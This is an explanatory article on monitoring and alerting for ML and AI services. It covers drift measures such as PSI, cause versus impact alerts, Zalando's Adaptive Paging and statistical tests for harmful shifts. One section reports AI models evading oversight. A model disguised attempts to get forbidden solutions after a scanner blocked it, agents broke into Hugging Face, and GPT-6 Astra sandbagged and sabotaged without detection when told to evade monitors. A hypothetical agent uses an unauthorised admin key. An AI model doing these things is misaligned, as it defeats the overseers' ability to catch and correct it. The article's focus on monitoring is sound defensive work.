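The banks' usual tool is the population stability index, or PSI, which measures how far a distribution has moved. The team divides the data into bins, which may be categories or ranges of a number. It takes the share of cases in each bin in an earlier period (the expected share) and the share now (the actual share), and calculates:

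PSI = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shop sorts customers' questions into three topics, and the mix changes as follows:

| Topic | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
| Returns | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

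The PSI is about 0.24. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product can be negative, and a rise in one topic cannot cancel a fall in another. The share of questions about materials rose by as much as the share about delivery fell, but the rise contributes more because it is proportionally larger, doubling the original share.

A result of 0.24 is above the customary alarm level of 0.2. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the documentation of a statistics program, describes 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one, but does not derive either number. In the credit-scoring literature, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. du Pisanie and colleagues attribute this rule to Lewis, while *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) credits the same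 levels to Siddiqi. By this rule, the shop has seen only a small change. All these levels are conventions, and Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real shifts.

The levels also don't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed and the shop compares two samples of 100 questions across ten topics, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With 10,000 questions in each sample, the average is about 0.002. Chance can also hide a shift. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the simulated population had shifted enough to give a PSI of about 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples came out below that level. The PSI also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in only one of the periods. This would happen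 if the shop started selling hats, because the expected share of questions about hats would be zero.

Two-sample tests take chance into account. Suppose a team has 1,000 questions from last month and 1,000 from today, and wants to know whether they could plausibly have come from the same source. It can mix all 2,000, split them at random into two equal piles, measure how much the piles differ, and repeat this thousands of times. If only one shuffle in 1,000 produces a difference at least as large as the one between the real samples, chance is a poor explanation for the real difference.

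Tests measure the difference between two samples in different ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits quantities with a natural order, such as question length, but not topics, which have no order. For every length, the team calculates the share of each sample that is that long or shorter, and the test uses the largest gap between the two shares at any length.

With enough data, these tests detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers go from 50% men to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a probability of 0.15% that chance would produce a change this large, so the bank would conclude that its customers have changed. (Their calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples would raise the figure to about 2.5%, still below the usual 5% limit.) A shop with a million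 conversations a day would get such a result almost daily.

They therefore also propose measures of how large a change is, whatever the sample size. The simplest is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the shop this is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 80%, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics. Neither the overlap nor the PSI shows whether the assistant's answers have become worse.

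### Knowing what to fix

After an impact alert, the shop's engineer still has to look for the fault in the documents, the search tool, the instructions and the model. An alert on empty searches points her to the search tool, and can go directly to the team that runs that tool. Ewaschuk thought a team with good enough dashboards could do without alerts on causes.

A cause alert helps more with the repair when the cause is specific. If an input field suddenly arrives empty, someone needs to restore it, but a PSI of 0.24 doesn't show what to repair. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the index cannot distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how the bank measures them, so somebody has to investigate. Minitab tells its users to look into the reasons for a shift and its effect on the model's performance. Yurdakul notes that in banking a high PSI may lead to an internal investigation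 or an audit by the Federal Reserve. Investigating is a specific task, so the alert can still be actionable, but it is rarely urgent enough to wake anyone.

### Traces before the damage

An attacker, or an agent that pursues its task by forbidden means, usually has to try several things before it does any damage. The attempts leave records, and alerting on them gives responders a chance to stop it in time.

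The records may look harmless one at a time. Suppose the shop's agent looks up orders, reads customers' addresses and sends emails, each hundreds of times a day. If it reads 400 addresses unrelated to its task and then emails an unknown recipient, something is probably wrong. A monitor that checks each action separately would approve all 401.

OpenAI cited one test as its reason for monitoring whole sequences of actions. Its long-running model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the next one so that the scanner would not recognise it. If it had obtained a good solution, its final answer would have been correct, and a check of the output alone would have found nothing wrong. The model also stated its purpose in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Developers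 read the reasoning as well because the same sequence of actions can be a mistake or a deliberate evasion, and the reasoning often shows which.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains how the company's newer monitoring works. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They need more computing power than the classifiers, so OpenAI runs the classifiers on everything and the investigators on only a few cases. Even so, the company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

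The evidence that this works comes mostly from OpenAI. Before giving staff access to the long-running model again, it replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replay. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also claims that the company's current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Those monitors were not running on the tests during which the agents broke in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs.

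Written reasoning may also become a weaker signal as models improve. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described it as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

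OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

As that last figure illustrates, this kind of alert becomes rarer if a model behaves better, but also if it writes less about what it is doing. A team whose alerts halve after it changes models can't tell from the count alone which has happened. Tool calls are more dependable in this respect because an agent has to make one to send an email, whether or not it writes down its reasoning. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, by customers as well as by its own staff.

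### Signals of misuse

When a person misuses the model, the request for help is the cause, and the impact may follow weeks later, where the operator can't see it. The usual detector is a classifier that reads requests and answers and scores them for risks such as fraud or weapons. A high score may block the answer, alert a reviewer, or change how the system treats the user. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk, which doesn't require an alert.

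Classifiers, like monitors that check single actions, can miss misuse that is spread across many requests. A spammer may ask for 5,000 product descriptions, one at a time and from dozens of accounts, and each request looks ordinary. Anthropic addressed this in December 2024 with Clio, a tool that looks for patterns across many conversations. A language model first records basic facts about each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups conversations with similar meanings, and the model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse without reading the conversations.

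Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordinated activity did, and the company removed the accounts. Its analysts also compared Clio's groups of conversations with the classifiers' results to find harmless conversations that the classifiers had flagged and harmful ones they had missed.

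In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for models that operate a computer. A language model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can recognise activity that is harmful only in aggregate, such as a click farm. Both methods need many conversations before a pattern appears, so they are better suited to opening a ticket for an investigator than to stopping someone mid-conversation.

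### What cause alerts cost

Cause rules still miss any cause that nobody thought of. For example, a rule for empty searches will not fire when the search finds last year's returns policy. Broader detectors help somewhat. Analysts using Clio don't have to specify the pattern in advance, and OpenAI's monitor looks for any sign that a model is bypassing a restriction. But somebody still has to choose which facts Clio extracts and which restrictions the monitor covers. OpenAI built its monitor only after seeing its long-running model fail in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

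Alerting on anything unusual doesn't solve the problem either. Rabenstein warned engineers against alerting on countless internal details and advised that any anomaly detection that pages people should be simple and robust.

Every added detector also brings false alarms. A team that tests 50 inputs a day at the usual 5% level should expect two or three alerts daily even when nothing has changed. Replacing the 50 tests with one test of the model's average prediction isn't safe. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that two inputs can shift in ways that cancel out in the average. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor for long-running models cautious, and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. Eidelman doubted that more warnings would help an overloaded team.

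## The case for using both, with different urgency

Many engineers use both kinds of alert but vary the urgency, so that alerts on impact page someone and most alerts on causes wait. Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, argue that sorting alerts into symptoms and causes is a distraction that adds needless work. Engineers have learned that symptom alerts are good and cause alerts are bad, so they worry about which kind a new rule is. But deciding whether the shop's empty searches are a symptom or a cause wouldn't show whether an alert on them is worth having.

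Davidovič and Beyer prefer to ask whether the alert meets a need. They suggest checking whether it arrived in time, reached the right person, described the problem usefully and led to some action. They also tolerate harmless alerts more than Ewaschuk does. In their view, software should alert a person when it has no safe automatic response, even if the person then finds that nothing is wrong, since the alert would be unnecessary if a program could have worked that out.

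### Three levels of alert

Their alternative is a pyramid with reactive alerts at its base. These alerts fire when the service is in immediate danger of missing its target but someone can still prevent it. Google's burn-rate rules are an example.

Proactive alerts, the middle level, fire when a trend would cause problems if it continued but the target is not yet at risk. Davidovič and Beyer's example, like Ewaschuk's, is storage that is about to run out. A week's warning gives engineers time to clear out old files, and if they don't, a reactive alert follows.

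Investigative alerts are at the top and cover unusual conditions that may or may not matter. For example, a program may keep restarting for no known reason while spare copies handle its work, or the number of people loading photos may suddenly change. A drift alert, such as the one for the shop's PSI of 0.24, is also investigative.

A team should add a level only when the levels below it work well and don't create too much work. Reactive alerts go to the engineers on call, while the others can also go to product developers. Investigative alerts can be limited to business hours.

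Davidovič and Beyer also give a way to check whether a team's target-based alerts are adequate. If more than one or two of the team's last ten incident reviews concern problems those alerts missed, the team should resist adding cause alerts, because either it is measuring the wrong thing or its definition of an outage is too sensitive. An AI team that counts every reply without a server error as a success would probably fail this check, and should start grading answers.

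The hierarchy keeps much of the distinction between symptoms and causes that it is meant to replace. Davidovič and Beyer place symptom alerts at the reactive level and cause alerts at the other two. They complain that people have built alerting on opinion rather than analysis, but offer no measurements of their own.

### Causes as context for an impact alert

The common compromise is to give alerts on causes less urgency. Rabenstein described how SoundCloud used "informational alerts" in addition to pages and tickets. These needed no action and notified nobody, but engineers could look them up while diagnosing a problem. He thought causes should trigger informational alerts, and sometimes tickets.

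The causes can also appear on the impact page, as Ewaschuk proposed. The shop's engineer might read that 9% of graded answers in the last hour were wrong, that empty searches rose from 2% to 40% at 14:05, and that somebody moved a folder at 14:03.

But an alert on impact may page the wrong person. An order at a large online shop can pass through more than 60 services, according to *Are We All on the Same Page?* (Mineiro, 2020). If every service has its own alerts, a failure in the accounting service sets off dozens or hundreds of alerts, although only the accounting team can fix the fault. Mineiro, who ran reliability engineering at the fashion retailer Zalando, called this the "Christmas Tree effect". If there is only one alert, on failed orders, it pages the team that owns the checkout, whichever service is at fault.

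### Adaptive Paging

Zalando's solution was Adaptive Paging, which keeps the single impact alert but chooses its recipient automatically. It relies on traces. A trace is the record of one request as it passes through the services, including which step called which and whether each step failed. In Mineiro's example, it works as follows:

1. A rule measures how often orders fail at the point where the website calls the checkout service. When too many fail, it raises one alert.
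2. Adaptive Paging collects traces of failed orders from that time.
3. In each trace, it starts at the "place order" step and checks every step called from there. Payment and risk assessment succeeded, but the order service failed, so it follows that branch.
4. It repeats the check on the order service's own calls. Stock and logistics succeeded, and accounting failed.
5. Accounting made no further calls, so it is the most probable source. The software looks up who is on call for accounting and pages that person.

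If several branches failed, the software scores each one using more traces, and at worst pages two teams instead of everyone. If a broken service leaves no record, the service that called it can supply its name. In a later talk with the same title, Mineiro (2023) called missing or poor records the biggest problem he had found.

Zalando also had to change when the alert fired. At first, it paged people whenever failures exceeded the target, so brief spikes set it off (Alves, 2021, *Tracing SRE's journey in Zalando*). Engineers added exceptions for the time of day and the amount of traffic, but the system was supposed to end that kind of manual tuning. Burn rates solved the problem. *Operation-Based SLOs* (Alves, 2022) reports that Zalando was still not using the method for slow responses, because it is hard to trace where a delay began.

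Google's book on running services cautions against this kind of automation, and Rabenstein quotes its advice to avoid "magic" systems that try to detect causality. Mineiro's rules are at least easy to follow by hand, and they determine only who gets the page, so somebody still gets it if the rules are wrong.

Mineiro still recommends the approach. At the QCon London conference in March 2026, he advised teams to start with impact alerts on their most important services and then add one adaptive rule. He now also wants an AI system to gather likely causes and possible fixes as soon as someone is paged.

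### What an AI product would have to trace

Adaptive Paging would not find the shop's moved folder, because every step in the trace counts as a success. The shop would first have to grade answers and attach each grade to its trace, so that the software knows which conversations to examine. It would then need a record of each step that could have spoiled the answer:

- **Retrieval:** the search query, the collection searched and the documents found. An empty list or last year's policy points to the search team or whoever maintains the documents.
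- **Prompt version:** which edition of the assistant's standing instructions was in use.
- **Model version:** which model the shop requested and which one actually answered, since a supplier may change it.
- **Tool calls:** which tool the assistant used, what it sent and what came back.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source telemetry project, publishes standard names for most of these records. Its list, *Gen AI*, covers retrieved documents, the model requested and the model that responded, tool calls and their results, and grades for answers. It includes a prompt's name and full text but no separate version number, which a team would have to add. *Gen AI* warns that the recorded messages are likely to contain personal information.

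Even with full records, following failed steps won't find a bad prompt, because a prompt doesn't fail at any particular step. The software would have to compare good and bad conversations instead. If version 12 of the prompt is used in 10% of all conversations but 90% of the bad ones, the page should go to whoever wrote version 12. If the shop switched every conversation to version 12 at once, it can compare them only with earlier conversations, which may have differed in other ways too.

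### When a cause alert should page someone

The compromise still needs a rule for exceptions, because some harm is done before an impact alert can fire. A page about a cause is useful only if it meets three conditions: someone can act on it to prevent harm, an impact page would come too late to prevent that harm, and the benefit is worth the interruptions.

**To justify waking an engineer, a signal should mean that serious harm is substantially more likely.** Another article for USENIX describes a typical failure, in which retries of failed requests rise by 2% and cross a threshold. Users notice nothing, so the engineers ignore the alert or raise the threshold. Even a proven cause may be a poor signal. In a conference talk published by USENIX (2016), a website went down because a program ran out of memory, but alerting on low memory would have been a mistake because low memory didn't consistently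 cause outages. A team can estimate the probability of harm from its record of past alerts and what followed them.

The warning should come early enough for someone to respond. If harm follows in ten seconds and an engineer needs ten minutes to respond, paging her won't prevent it unless software can hold off the harm until she arrives. A very early warning doesn't justify a page either, so a storage system that will fill up in a week should get a ticket instead.

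**A cause alert should page someone only if waiting for the impact alert would do more harm than the false alarms.** The shop's empty-search rule raises 30 false alerts and catches 10 real failures a year. Suppose each failure makes 15% of answers wrong, so that the impact alert pages someone after 29 minutes. If the search rule paged someone after 10 minutes, it would spare about 2,000 customers a wrong answer each time, or 20,000 a year. The shop's target allows that many wrong answers every four days. Waking someone needlessly 30 times a year is probably not worth it if the wrong answers are about return deadlines, but it might be if they are about allergies.

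The three conditions lead to different results for three alerts the shop might consider.

The first is a shift in input language, with the share of questions in Polish rising overnight from 2% to 15%. The shop may have started advertising in Poland, and many models handle Polish well, so the shift alone is weak evidence of harm. If 12% of the Polish answers were wrong and all others were right, 1.8% of answers would be wrong overall. That is a burn rate of 3.6, which calls for a ticket under Google's rules. The shift should therefore also open a ticket, asking a Polish speaker to review a sample of answers because the automatic grader may be worse in Polish too. The case for a page would be much stronger if the shop knew that its allergy warnings didn't work in Polish.

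The second alert concerns a new model version that refuses 4% of requests instead of 2%. This is already partly an impact, because some customers with reasonable questions have gone without answers, although some of the extra refusals may be correct. The probable cause, the new version, is also known. But even if every extra refusal were a mistake, the burn rate would be 4, which is too low for a page. A page would also add little if the shop first tries the new version on 1% of conversations. After three hours, the new version would have refused about 50 of 1,250 requests instead of 25, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Software can then restore the old version and open a ticket for the engineer in charge of the release.

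The third is an agent using credentials (passwords or access keys) that it was not given. The shop let the agent read orders, but the log shows it using an administrator's key. An engineer may have granted the key and forgotten to record it. If not, the agent has access that the shop meant to withhold, and could delete customer records or send them out. The alert should pause the agent automatically, as OpenAI's newer monitor can, and page someone at once, because a leak is permanent, while a false alarm only wakes one person and delays one task. A ticket would not be enough even with the agent paused, because the key still works and other copies of the agent may have it.

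### Does using both mean more alerts?

One objection is that a team with two kinds of alert will have more alerts than a team with one. Zalando's experience supports this, as Alves reports that even teams that adopted the new impact alerts did not turn off their old cause alerts. Davidovič and Beyer describe the same reluctance to remove alerts, since any alert might one day catch something important. Turning pages into tickets can also just move the excess to the ticket queue. Davidovič and Beyer describe teams that declare "ticket bankruptcy", closing a large batch of tickets to start again.

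Their reply is to remove alerts from the top of the pyramid down, first investigative and then proactive, until the number is manageable. The team should add them back only after it has kept the load reasonable for a month or longer. Causes that appear only as context on an impact page don't add to the count.

Zalando tried the pruning on its own reliability department for three months. Engineers set targets for services such as storing metrics and searching traces, then met weekly to review the previous week's alerts and incidents and decide which cause alerts they could safely turn off. According to Alves, they disabled more than 30. Alerts fell from two a day to about one a week, the share of false alerts fell from 56% to 0%, and the department missed no relevant incident that affected users. The engineers complained that their shifts had become too calm, so they began regular practice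 sessions to keep their skills up.

This is a company's account of its own method, with no comparison group, and at one alert a week the 0% is based on few cases. The services were also ordinary software whose failures show up quickly. The trial suggests that a team can add impact alerts and end up with fewer alerts overall if someone has the time and authority to delete the old ones. At Zalando, senior management had backed the deletions.

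## Do cause signals predict harm?

A cause-based alert is useful only if the condition it detects makes harm more likely. Researchers have tested this most for drift, because they can change a model's inputs on purpose and measure how its accuracy changes.

The shop's questions illustrate the difficulty. When questions about materials doubled from 20% to 40% of the total, the population stability index (PSI) was 0.24, enough to set off a customary alarm. But the PSI depends only on the mix of topics. The effect on customers depends on how often the assistant is right about each topic:

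| Situation | PSI | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate on every topic | 0.24 | 95% | 95% |
| 95% on delivery and returns, 70% on materials | 0.24 | 90% | 85% |
| 95% on delivery and returns, 99% on materials | 0.24 | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| 95% on every topic; same questions, new returns period | 0 | 95% | 85.5% |

The same alarm can therefore accompany no change, a loss or a small improvement. In the last row, customers ask the same questions as before, but the shop has shortened its returns period and the assistant still gives the old one. If a third of the returns questions are about the deadline, about a tenth of all answers become wrong while the PSI stays at zero. Statisticians call this a concept shift, because the correct answers have changed, and an alert on inputs cannot detect it when the inputs stay the same. They call a change in the inputs alone a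 covariate shift.

A shop that knew its accuracy on each topic could alert on the expected fall in accuracy instead of the PSI. The shop would need enough checked answers on every topic, and the alert would still miss the new returns period.

### How often a shift does harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They added noise, rotated and zoomed the images, or removed examples of one digit or object, and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 of the new images. The best detector compared an image classifier's output probabilities on old and new images. It found 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it found 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones.

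Whether such an alert fires depends on how far the data have moved and how much data the team has collected, neither of which measures harm. In one test, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The detectors correctly found a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images.

The detectors also fired on the original handwritten digits, which were supposed to be split at random into a training set and a test set. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion random splits, but a check for harm found none. This alert would have woken an engineer for a real difference that needed no fix.

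Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024) give a rough idea of how common harmless shifts are. They used four datasets, including house prices, bicycle hire and credit applications. Before training each model, they removed most of the examples of some group, such as 80% of the cases above the median on one feature. After training, they gradually added the missing cases to the model's inputs to simulate a new population appearing after release.

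This produced 7,273 shifts. A statistical test on the models' true errors found that the average error rose in 1,218 of them (17%) and the share of large errors rose in 2,971 (41%). A flawless drift detector would have fired on all 7,273, so its precision would have been 17% or 41%, depending on the definition of harm. Both figures are below Ewaschuk's 50% threshold for a broken alert.

These percentages don't carry over directly to real systems. The shifts were artificial and designed to expose weaknesses in the models, which should make harm more common than usual. But the test may have missed small increases in error.

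### What teams do with a drift alert

Practitioners have the same problem. In five of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, participants could easily detect shifts but struggled to tell technical faults from harmless changes. One said that the metrics "naturally go up or down". Participants usually asked a business analyst, who might know about a marketing campaign or a supply problem. The teams had no systematic record of such events, so someone had to ask again at each alert.

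Responding automatically can make things worse. One participant described temporary events that affected the training data. The team retrained the model, which adapted to these events and then performed worse when they ended. Eidelman's advice to automate the response instead of alerting a person would do harm here, because retraining is the wrong response to a temporary change.

Some teams found easy ways to make the signal clearer. One acted on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as when more input values were missing and the model's predictions had also changed. Others looked at each group of customers separately, because a national holiday should affect sales in one country, whereas a fault inside the system may affect every group. One team saw its predictions shift in all groups, and the cause was an outage in a service the model depended on. These are anecdotes, and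 nobody reported how much precision improved.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a more direct check. The team trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, picks the inputs that the classifier is most confident are new, and has people label them. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labelled examples than labelling the whole sample would. At that rate, the shop's staff would have to check 10 to 100 answers for 10,000 new questions, which is reasonable for a ticket. The check may exaggerate the harm because the most unusual questions are often the hardest.

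### Tracking the error instead of the shift

Another approach is to track the model's errors and ignore shifts that don't increase them. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a statistical test for this. The main difficulty is that a team checks its error rate repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated an ordinary test, set to a 10% chance of a false alarm, as new data arrived, and the overall chance of a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

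Their test works as follows:

1. Before release, people check a sample of the model's answers. The team calculates an upper bound on the model's normal error rate.
2. The team chooses a tolerance, which is the increase in errors it is willing to ignore.
3. After release, each time the team learns whether another answer was right, it recalculates a lower bound on the live error rate. This bound is called a confidence sequence, and it is cautious enough to remain valid however often the team looks.
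4. The alert fires when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 5% of 1,000 checked answers wrong, with an upper bound of 7.5% on its error rate. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the alert fires once the team can be confident that the live error rate is above 12.5%.

If errors have not risen by more than the tolerance, the test guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the team chooses, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including a new returns period. But the test is so cautious that if the assistant's error rate rose to 12%, the alert would probably never fire, even though the increase would exceed the tolerance.

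The guarantee depends on the shop learning the correct answers for a representative sample of live cases, possibly after a delay. If it checked only conversations that led to complaints, it would overestimate the error rate.

The test also reacts slowly after a long good record, because it uses the average since release. If the assistant answered 10,000 questions with 5% errors and then started getting 20% wrong, it would have to answer another 10,000 before the average reached 12.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with every case and alerting when any of the tests fires. This will eventually cause a false alarm, but the team can set the average number of cases before one occurs. A related method from *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects larger increases in error sooner, on average.

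Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on handwritten digits that had been blurred, crossed with a zigzag line, or moved within the frame. Moving a digit looks like the mildest of these changes to a person, but only that change consistently set off the alert. In photographs with three densities of fog, only the thickest fog did so. An engineer could easily misjudge the harm by looking at the new inputs.

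### Estimating errors without correct answers

A bank can't wait a year to find out which loans went bad before it checks its credit model. Amoukou and colleagues therefore estimate the errors by training a second model to predict, from the input alone, how wrong the first model will be. Predicting the errors can be easier than the original task. One image classifier they tested did badly on pictures of men with blond hair, so the second model could predict many of its errors just by recognising blond men.

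The estimates are usually poor and averaging them works badly, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to separate large errors from small ones. They use labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one above which an error counts as large and one above which an estimate causes the method to flag the case. They pick the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags. After release, the method tracks the share of cases flagged, subtracts the share of wrong flags found in the labelled data, and alerts when the remainder has clearly increased.

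The false alarm guarantee is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, but it requires the additional assumption that wrong flags don't become more common after release. Wrong flags would become more common if the shop received many questions that look difficult but the assistant answers correctly. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

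The method can also miss harm. The second model uses only the inputs, so a new returns period would not change its estimates. A tenth of the answers would become wrong without triggering the alert.

On the artificial shifts, the method had an average sensitivity of 83%, and 11% of its alerts were false. Averaging the estimated errors gave a sensitivity of 67%, and 41% of the alerts were false. Amoukou and colleagues also ran a more natural test on United States census data. For each state and Puerto Rico, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states from 2014 to 2018. Only about 2% of the alerts were false, but the method caught just 48% of the harmful shifts. A team could take such an alert seriously, but the lack of one would not mean the model was fine.

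### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a different kind of test, which takes the form of a bet. Each time the team learns a correct answer, the method ranks the model's error among its earlier errors. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that it will be among the largest. A simple version of the bet multiplies her money by:

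1.5 − p

Here p is the share of earlier errors that are larger than the new one. If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5, and she gains nothing on average. If the model gets worse and p is 0.1 every time, each bet multiplies her money by 1.4, and she has more than $100 after 14 cases. If nothing has changed, the probability that she ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, so a team that alerts at $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

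As Podkopaev and Ramdas objected, earlier tests of this kind detect any departure from the past. In their simulations, the gambler's winnings looked much the same during slow harmless and slow harmful drifts. When a harmful shift was present from the start, the test missed it because it had no better period to compare against.

To handle harmless shifts, WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. When that test finds a change, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. If the shop gets more questions about materials, for example, WATCH compares new errors mainly with earlier errors on materials. The two tests also help with diagnosis. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from anything the model has seen. If only the error test detects one, the correct answers have probably changed, as with the new returns period.

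But WATCH defines harm more narrowly than the shop would. It is designed for models that give a range with each prediction, and it widens the ranges when the inputs become harder. It counts a shift as harmless if the ranges still contain the true value at the stated rate. Suppose again that the assistant answers only 70% of questions about materials correctly. If the share of these questions doubles, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but its error rate on them stays the same. WATCH would treat this as a shift it can adapt to, even though more customers would receive wrong answers.

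The guarantee also requires that the weights be accurate and that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues left the second condition out of the first four versions of their paper and have since corrected the theory. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

One experiment used data on medical spending and introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases. The ordinary betting test fired even though the model's predicted ranges contained the true value more often after the shift than before. WATCH adapted and did not fire. When harmful concept shifts were introduced in three datasets, WATCH took between 116 and 190 cases on average to detect them, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test took between 537 and 803. WATCH's advantage was much smaller when the comparison used versions of both methods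 designed to find the moment of change, and on the bicycle-hire data there was practically none.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether a model's average error since release has risen too far above its normal level, while limiting false alarms. Prediction-powered methods combine many labels produced by a model with a few produced by people. Suppose an automatic grader marks 8% of 50,000 of the shop's answers as wrong. Staff check 1,000 of the 50,000 and find 5% wrong, where the grader marked 7% wrong. The grader seems to overstate errors by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. The shop can use the grader's large sample without assuming that its labels are accurate.

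### When a prediction changes the outcome

All these comparisons assume that the team can measure how good the model is once the outcomes arrive, which may be false if people act on its predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment, which can affect whether the patient returns. Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity.

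Suppose the model marks 100 patients as likely to return without follow-up, and 60 of them would. Doctors schedule appointments for the 80 they worry about most, including 54 of those 60. Of the 20 patients without an appointment, 6 return. The hospital can see what happens without follow-up only for these 20, so the model appears to be right about 30% of the patients it marks instead of 60%.

The same behaviour can make the model look better than it is at identifying safe patients. Suppose it marks 200 patients as unlikely to return, and 16 of them would return without follow-up, so it is right 92% of the time. Doctors schedule follow-up appointments for 50 of them, including 10 of the 16. Six of the remaining 150 return, so the model appears to be right 96% of the time.

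An alert based on the 30% could fire when nothing is wrong, and one based on the 96% could fail to fire while the model deteriorates. The figures may also change when only the doctors' behavior has changed, for instance because they trust the model more. Performativity is mainly a problem for impact alerts, but it also makes drift alerts harder to evaluate, because a hospital has to use the same distorted figures to check whether past drift led to worse predictions.

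Feng and colleagues describe several corrections. The hospital can assign some follow-up appointments at random, if that is acceptable. It can also give more weight to patients who went without an appointment when similar patients usually get one. If one in five such patients goes without, that patient counts as five. This weighting fails if doctors always follow the model's advice, because every marked patient then gets an appointment.

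Their other correction checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group of patients, given the treatment each patient received. It doesn't need these weights, but it does need the hospital's records to include whatever influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes.

They compared these methods in 12 simulated scenarios in which patients' true risk suddenly rose. Monitoring without any correction was fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the doctors' decisions had pushed its figures down before the change, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. Random assignment led to faster detection only when the change affected patients with appointments. Of the corrected methods, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most sensitive, but its alerts are harder to interpret because they may come from one small group or from a model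 that was overconfident from the start.

### What this means for language models

The experiments described here used image classifiers, models of tabular data and simulated patients, so they don't show how well a shift in users' questions predicts worse answers from a chat assistant.

Anthropic's recent faults suggest that input alerts would miss many problems, because the misconfigured server, the routing error and the instruction to keep replies short did not come from a change in what users asked. An alert on the configuration change would have been closer to the cause. But operators change servers and instructions all the time, usually without harm, so such an alert would also need evidence of its precision.

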